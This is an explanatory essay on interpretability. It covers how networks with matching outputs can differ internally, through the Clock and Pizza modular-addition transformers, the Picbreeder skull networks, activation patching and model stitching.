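Anyone who has the weights of two networks can look for differences that their outputs don't show. Small networks trained on arithmetic are useful for testing ways to do this, because researchers can check them on every possible input and have worked out in detail how some of them reach their answers.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

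Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59. The two networks they studied most closely gave the right answer for all 3,481 (59²) possible pairs of numbers.

Both networks turn each number into a vector and place these vectors around circles. On a twelve-hour circle, each step is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The networks differ in how they combine the two positions.

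The Clock algorithm adds the angles. Here the total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. To add angles using coordinates, a network has to multiply, because

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, in which some of the inputs determine how much weight others get.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions. With angles measured from the horizontal axis, 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5), so their midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210°. Doubling this angle also gives 420°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around such lines look like slices of pizza.

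A network can roughly double the angle without multiplying its inputs. From a midpoint (x, y), it computes

u = |x| − |y|

v = ( |x + y| − |x − y| ) / √2

In the example, u is 0.18 and v is 0.35, so (u, v) points at about 63°. The nearest of the twelve positions is 60°, which gives the answer 2. ReLU units can compute absolute values easily, but the trained network used a more complicated version of this formula.

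The table shows three sums with the answer 2.

| Sum | Total angle (Clock) | Direction of midpoint (Pizza) | Distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 60° | 30° | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 60° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 60° | none | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the Pizza algorithm. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, but 11 + 5 has a different answer, 4, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish the two sums. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

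### Telling the two algorithms apart

If w is the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

Pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| · cos( w(a + b − c) )

Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on the difference between a and b.

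Zhong and colleagues used this to define two measurements. One is distance irrelevance, the typical variation in the correct answer's score among sums with the same a − b, divided by the score's variation over all sums. It is low if a − b largely determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's vector affects an output score in the same way as the same change to the second number's vector. It is the average cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two vectors. The Pizza algorithm should have a gradient symmetricity close to 1, because the midpoint depends only on the sum of the vectors. The Clock algorithm should have a lower value, because the effect of changing one vector depends on the other.

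One network had ordinary attention. The other had fixed attention weights, so it could only add its inputs before passing them to the ReLU units.

| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The results suggest that the first network uses the Pizza algorithm and the second uses the Clock algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the first network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

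The networks' outputs match only in the sense that their disagreement rate is zero on every possible input. Distance irrelevance is computed from output scores alone, so anyone who could see those scores could use it to tell the networks apart. Gradient symmetricity, however, requires access to the networks' internals.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism was active and found a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock. Some networks may combine the two, and many use neither. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) gave each number a two-entry vector, which makes the arrangement easy to see. Most of these networks formed grids, but many of them failed on sums left out of training, so their outputs did not match.

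### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

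This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime, but each circle provides a looser condition by giving high scores to candidates near the correct answer on that circle and low scores to the rest. The fixed-attention network mainly used three circles, with steps of 3/59, 17/59 and 44/59 of a full turn. The Clock formula gives the correct answer a score of 1 on each circle and the best wrong answer a score of 0.994 on any single circle. The correct answer's total over the three circles is 3, while no wrong answer totals more than 1.94.

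McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed for a clear gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number at which the sums wrap round. Both types of network followed this pattern, as did plain networks without attention. Replacing hidden units with fitted sine waves usually did not reduce accuracy, though later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use circles that correspond to exact remainders.

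None of this refutes the earlier study. McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of links that programmers can implement with different data structures, so they accept that Clock and Pizza differ in detail. Their description is still specific enough that a network could fail to fit it. For example, one-layer networks without learned number vectors use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than the logarithmic rule requires.

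Whether two networks perform the "same computation" depends on the level of description. Both networks combine several loose conditions, but one adds angles and the other, the Pizza network, takes midpoints. The general description explains why a few circles suffice. The detailed description is needed to predict which sums would go wrong first if the activations were noisy, because only the Pizza network should have particular trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

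### Two networks that draw the same skull

A strange example of matching outputs with different internals comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors chose their favourites from 15 pictures, and the site produced the next 15 by randomly altering and combining the networks behind those favourites.

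In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) converted a Picbreeder network that draws a skull into an equivalent layered network. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the picture. The two pictures look identical.

The probes here are all 65,536 pixels, so they test the whole picture. The networks could still differ at coordinates between the pixels, and the copy may have colour errors too small to see.

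One can also draw each hidden unit's activations as a picture. The bred network has only 24 distinct pictures, which are orderly and mostly symmetrical. The copy's pictures are irregular patchworks, and the left–right symmetry appears only in its output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made an eye wink. In a bred network that draws an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained copies usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

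They call the copy's internals a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network do what a single rule could do, such as drawing both halves of the face. "Entangled" means that changing one feature also disturbs unrelated ones. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The copy's hidden units might look disorderly only because the useful patterns are combinations of units. However, their principal components were only slightly more orderly, and changing weights in random combinations gave much the same contrast as changing them one at a time. Copies made entirely of ReLU units were also disorderly.

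Kumar and colleagues published selected examples of weight changes, but also released the full set. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) made the test less subjective in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They slightly altered each nonzero weight and asked a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, whether the result still showed the object. The score is the share of weights that pass. Trained networks scored zero after three standard methods of removing weights. Removing near-duplicate units instead gave scores above zero, which peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture.

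### Toy pictures and an unusual history

The comparison covers only three pictures in detail: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Each network takes a couple of coordinates as input and learns a single image. These networks are very different from a language model, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy problem. They think it shows that good performance doesn't guarantee orderly internals, but they leave open how common disorderly internals are in large models.

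The bred networks also have a very unusual history, since every generation consisted of randomly altered networks and people kept the pictures they liked. Unlike the training used for the copy, this process favours networks whose pictures survive random changes to the weights, which is close to what the weight test measures.

It is also unclear which part of that history matters. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, long before anything like a face, so later pictures could build on it. The networks started small and grew, and people chose the direction. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a finished picture as its target, produced larger networks than breeding had, which suggests the algorithm alone isn't responsible. The wiring matters too, since some of the hidden patterns became symmetrical when Do and colleagues kept a bred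 network's sparse connections and retrained its other weights.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreates Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of human visitors. This could help isolate the effect of human choice, but the study wasn't designed to reproduce the quality of the original networks' internals.

Hidden patterns can apparently be made more regular without breeding. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom co-authored the original study, trained a network to draw the butterfly while a second network compressed each hidden unit's pattern into two numbers and then reconstructed it. Training penalized the first network when the reconstruction was poor. This network drew almost the same butterfly as one trained without the penalty, but its hidden patterns were more regular.

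The penalty directly rewards regular patterns, so their appearance doesn't show that they are useful. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers on division modulo 97. Networks often fit the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones. With the most effective version of the penalty, the median network reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with only weight decay, the usual method of keeping weights small.

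### Changing weights or activations

Changing part of a network and observing the effect can reveal differences between networks whose ordinary outputs match. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as ones that can be equivalent under normal observation but respond differently to interventions.

In the worked example, the outputs of networks f and g match on the five probes from −2 to 2. If we replace the activation of f's first hidden unit with its mean over the probes, 0.6, f's outputs become −1.4, −0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so f still distinguishes the negative inputs. If we do the same to g's only hidden unit, g returns 0 for every probe.

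The replacement value matters. Setting g's unit to zero instead would make every output −10, mainly because of the unit's built-in offset. The unit also never takes the value zero on these probes.

Changes to weights also need a sensible scale. Adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight of f's first unit raises the output at x = 1 by 0.1. The rescaled version, which uses (1/5) · ReLU(5x), computes the same function, but the same addition raises its output by 0.5. Increasing the weight by 10% instead has the same effect in both versions.

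Activation patching is a more targeted test. Researchers run a network on one input, save some of its activations, and insert them while the network processes another input. If the result moves towards the output for the first input, the inserted activations carry information that the network uses.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied how three language models process words with more than one meaning. The activations for different meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, yet the predictions differed most near the end of the network. Patching showed that the differences remaining in the late layers determined the predictions, even though they looked small by similarity scores. The models separated the meanings equally well, but removing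 one layer at a time showed that they were vulnerable to the loss of different layers.

### Training both networks on the same new data

Two networks with the same outputs can learn different things from the same example. Suppose we train f and g to return 2 for the input 1, adjusting only the weights from their hidden units to the output.

Only f's first hidden unit is active at x = 1, so training raises that unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 2. This has no effect on negative inputs, and f(−1) is still −1. The hidden unit of g has an activation of 11 at x = 1, so its outgoing weight has to rise from 1 to 12/11. At x = −1 the same unit has an activation of 9, so

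g(−1) = 9 · (12/11) − 10 ≈ −0.18

Before training, both networks returned −1 for this input. Training on the new example, which did not involve negative numbers, changed g's answer for this input but not f's.

Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured internals make further learning harder. Their weight changes test this only indirectly, because training changes many weights together to reduce the error and may not make the changes that ruin the picture. A more direct test would be to train both skull networks on part of a new picture, such as the same skull with its mouth open, and compare how well they fill in the rest.

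Such a test needs several fine-tuning runs per network because results can vary between runs, as they did for McCoy and colleagues' BERT models.

### Model stitching

Model stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. Klabunde and colleagues describe the usual procedure.

1. Run an input through the first network up to a chosen layer.
2. Pass the activations through a small stitching layer, which is usually linear.
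3. Feed the result into the remaining layers of the second network.
4. Train only the stitching layer, using either the correct answers or the second network's outputs.
5. Compare the combined network's accuracy with that of the second network.

If the accuracy is about the same, the first network's activations contain the information that the rest of the second network needs, in a form that the stitching layer can convert. This doesn't mean that the activations match. Stitching works perfectly in both directions between f and g for any input above −10. To go from f to g, the stitching layer computes

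h₁ − h₂ + 10

from f's two hidden activations. To go from g to f, it turns g's hidden activation h into the pair (h − 10, 0). The output layer of f subtracts the second value from the first and gets x, as it should. But at x = −2, that layer receives (−2, 0) instead of its usual (0, 2), and no ReLU unit can have an activation of −2.

Something like this may happen in large networks. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports high accuracy even when the stitched layers come from very different depths. One explanation discussed in the paper is that the stitching layer produces activations unlike those the second network normally receives, but that still lead to the correct answer.

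Stitching can also hide differences in what networks rely on. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), the standard method can join models that use different cues, and the combined model can use cues that were new to both models. A stricter version of stitching substantially reduced the use of new cues.

A simple control is to stitch from an untrained network with random weights, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests as a measure of unwanted learning. If this works almost as well as stitching from the trained network, much of the success comes from the stitching layer and the layers after it.

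*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the stitching layer to reproduce the second network's activations directly. On the five probes, the best linear fit from g's hidden unit to f's two units explains only 78% of their variance, because a straight line can't reproduce the bend at zero. Direct matching therefore detects a difference that stitched accuracy misses.

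### What stitching measures

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a more precise account of what a successful stitch shows. They start from the fact that information is useful only to a predictor that can extract it. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information that activations Z provide about an answer Y is

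H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve, first without any input and then with Z as input. The loss on one example is −ln of the probability the predictor gives to the correct answer.

Here the family of predictors is the second network's last layers, with or without a stitching layer in front. If the best stitched network has a higher loss than the second network on its own, the gap is the usable information that the second network's activations provide beyond the first's. A gap of zero means the first network's activations are good enough for this task and this kind of stitching layer.

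This has to hold in both directions. In the earlier example with four photos, unit A responds to dogs and unit C to indoor scenes. Suppose one network's layer contains both units, another's contains only A, and the task is to name both the animal and the setting. The best possible accuracy is 100% with both units and 50% with A alone. Stitching from the larger layer to the smaller one gives 50%, which matches the smaller network's own accuracy, but stitching the other way also gives 50%, which is half the larger network's accuracy. Almudévar and Ortega divide stitched accuracy by the receiving network's own accuracy and take the lower of the two ratios, which is 0.5 here.

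If the task is only to name the animal, both ratios are 1. Similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any simpler task derived from it, but not the reverse. The most demanding task is to reproduce everything the activations encode about the input, which corresponds to representational similarity. Representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity in their sense.

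A more flexible stitching layer can raise the measured similarity between activations but never lower it, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of the layer. CKA scores closely tracked those from a stitching layer that allows only rotation and uniform rescaling.

They tested the theory on 58 image classifiers, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. Success often differed considerably between the two directions. Pairs that could reproduce each other's activations almost always had high stitched accuracy, but many pairs with high stitched accuracy could not do this. The study did not stitch convolutional networks to fully connected ones, and it did not include transformers, so it is unclear how well the results apply to language models.

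Almudévar and Ortega define functional similarity by whether activations support the same task, while Klabunde and colleagues define it by comparing the networks' outputs. Two networks can be perfectly stitchable and still give different answers if their last layers use the same information differently.

### When internal differences matter

Internal differences matter little to someone who just wants to replace one network with another, provided that inputs keep coming from the same distribution and nobody changes the weights. Under those conditions, only the outputs affect users. For example, the trained skull network can replace the bred one if it is only needed to produce that skull.

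Compressing the replacement would break those conditions. The linear-network results showed that networks with identical outputs can differ in how much small errors in their weights affect them, so an engineer who plans to round the weights should test the rounded version.

Responses to new inputs are harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were animals. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. They take GPT-3's errors as evidence that it had separate mechanisms for the same kind of addition. But three trials are very few, and we can't tell from a wrong answer what mechanism produced it.

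Kumar and colleagues reply that a newer model may still have separate mechanisms and have learned the right answer in more cases. That is possible, but correct answers can't show whether it is true. Interventions could, for example by disabling the units used to add pencils and checking whether the model can still add chickens.

Networks with different internals can also give the same answers on new inputs. The Clock and Pizza networks both answer every possible sum correctly, so their answers can't differ on any new sum.

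There is more reason to examine a network's internals when someone plans to train it further. The example of f and g proves that networks with equal outputs can learn differently, and the results on division suggest that more regular internals can speed up learning. The size of this effect in large models is still unknown.

Internal differences matter most when researchers want to apply an explanation of one network to another. An explanation of the Pizza network would include its low scores for nearly opposite numbers, and that part would be wrong for the Clock network. The more general explanation, that several circles together single out the correct answer, applies to both. Researchers should therefore repeat the interventions that supported an explanation in the first network before relying on it for a second.
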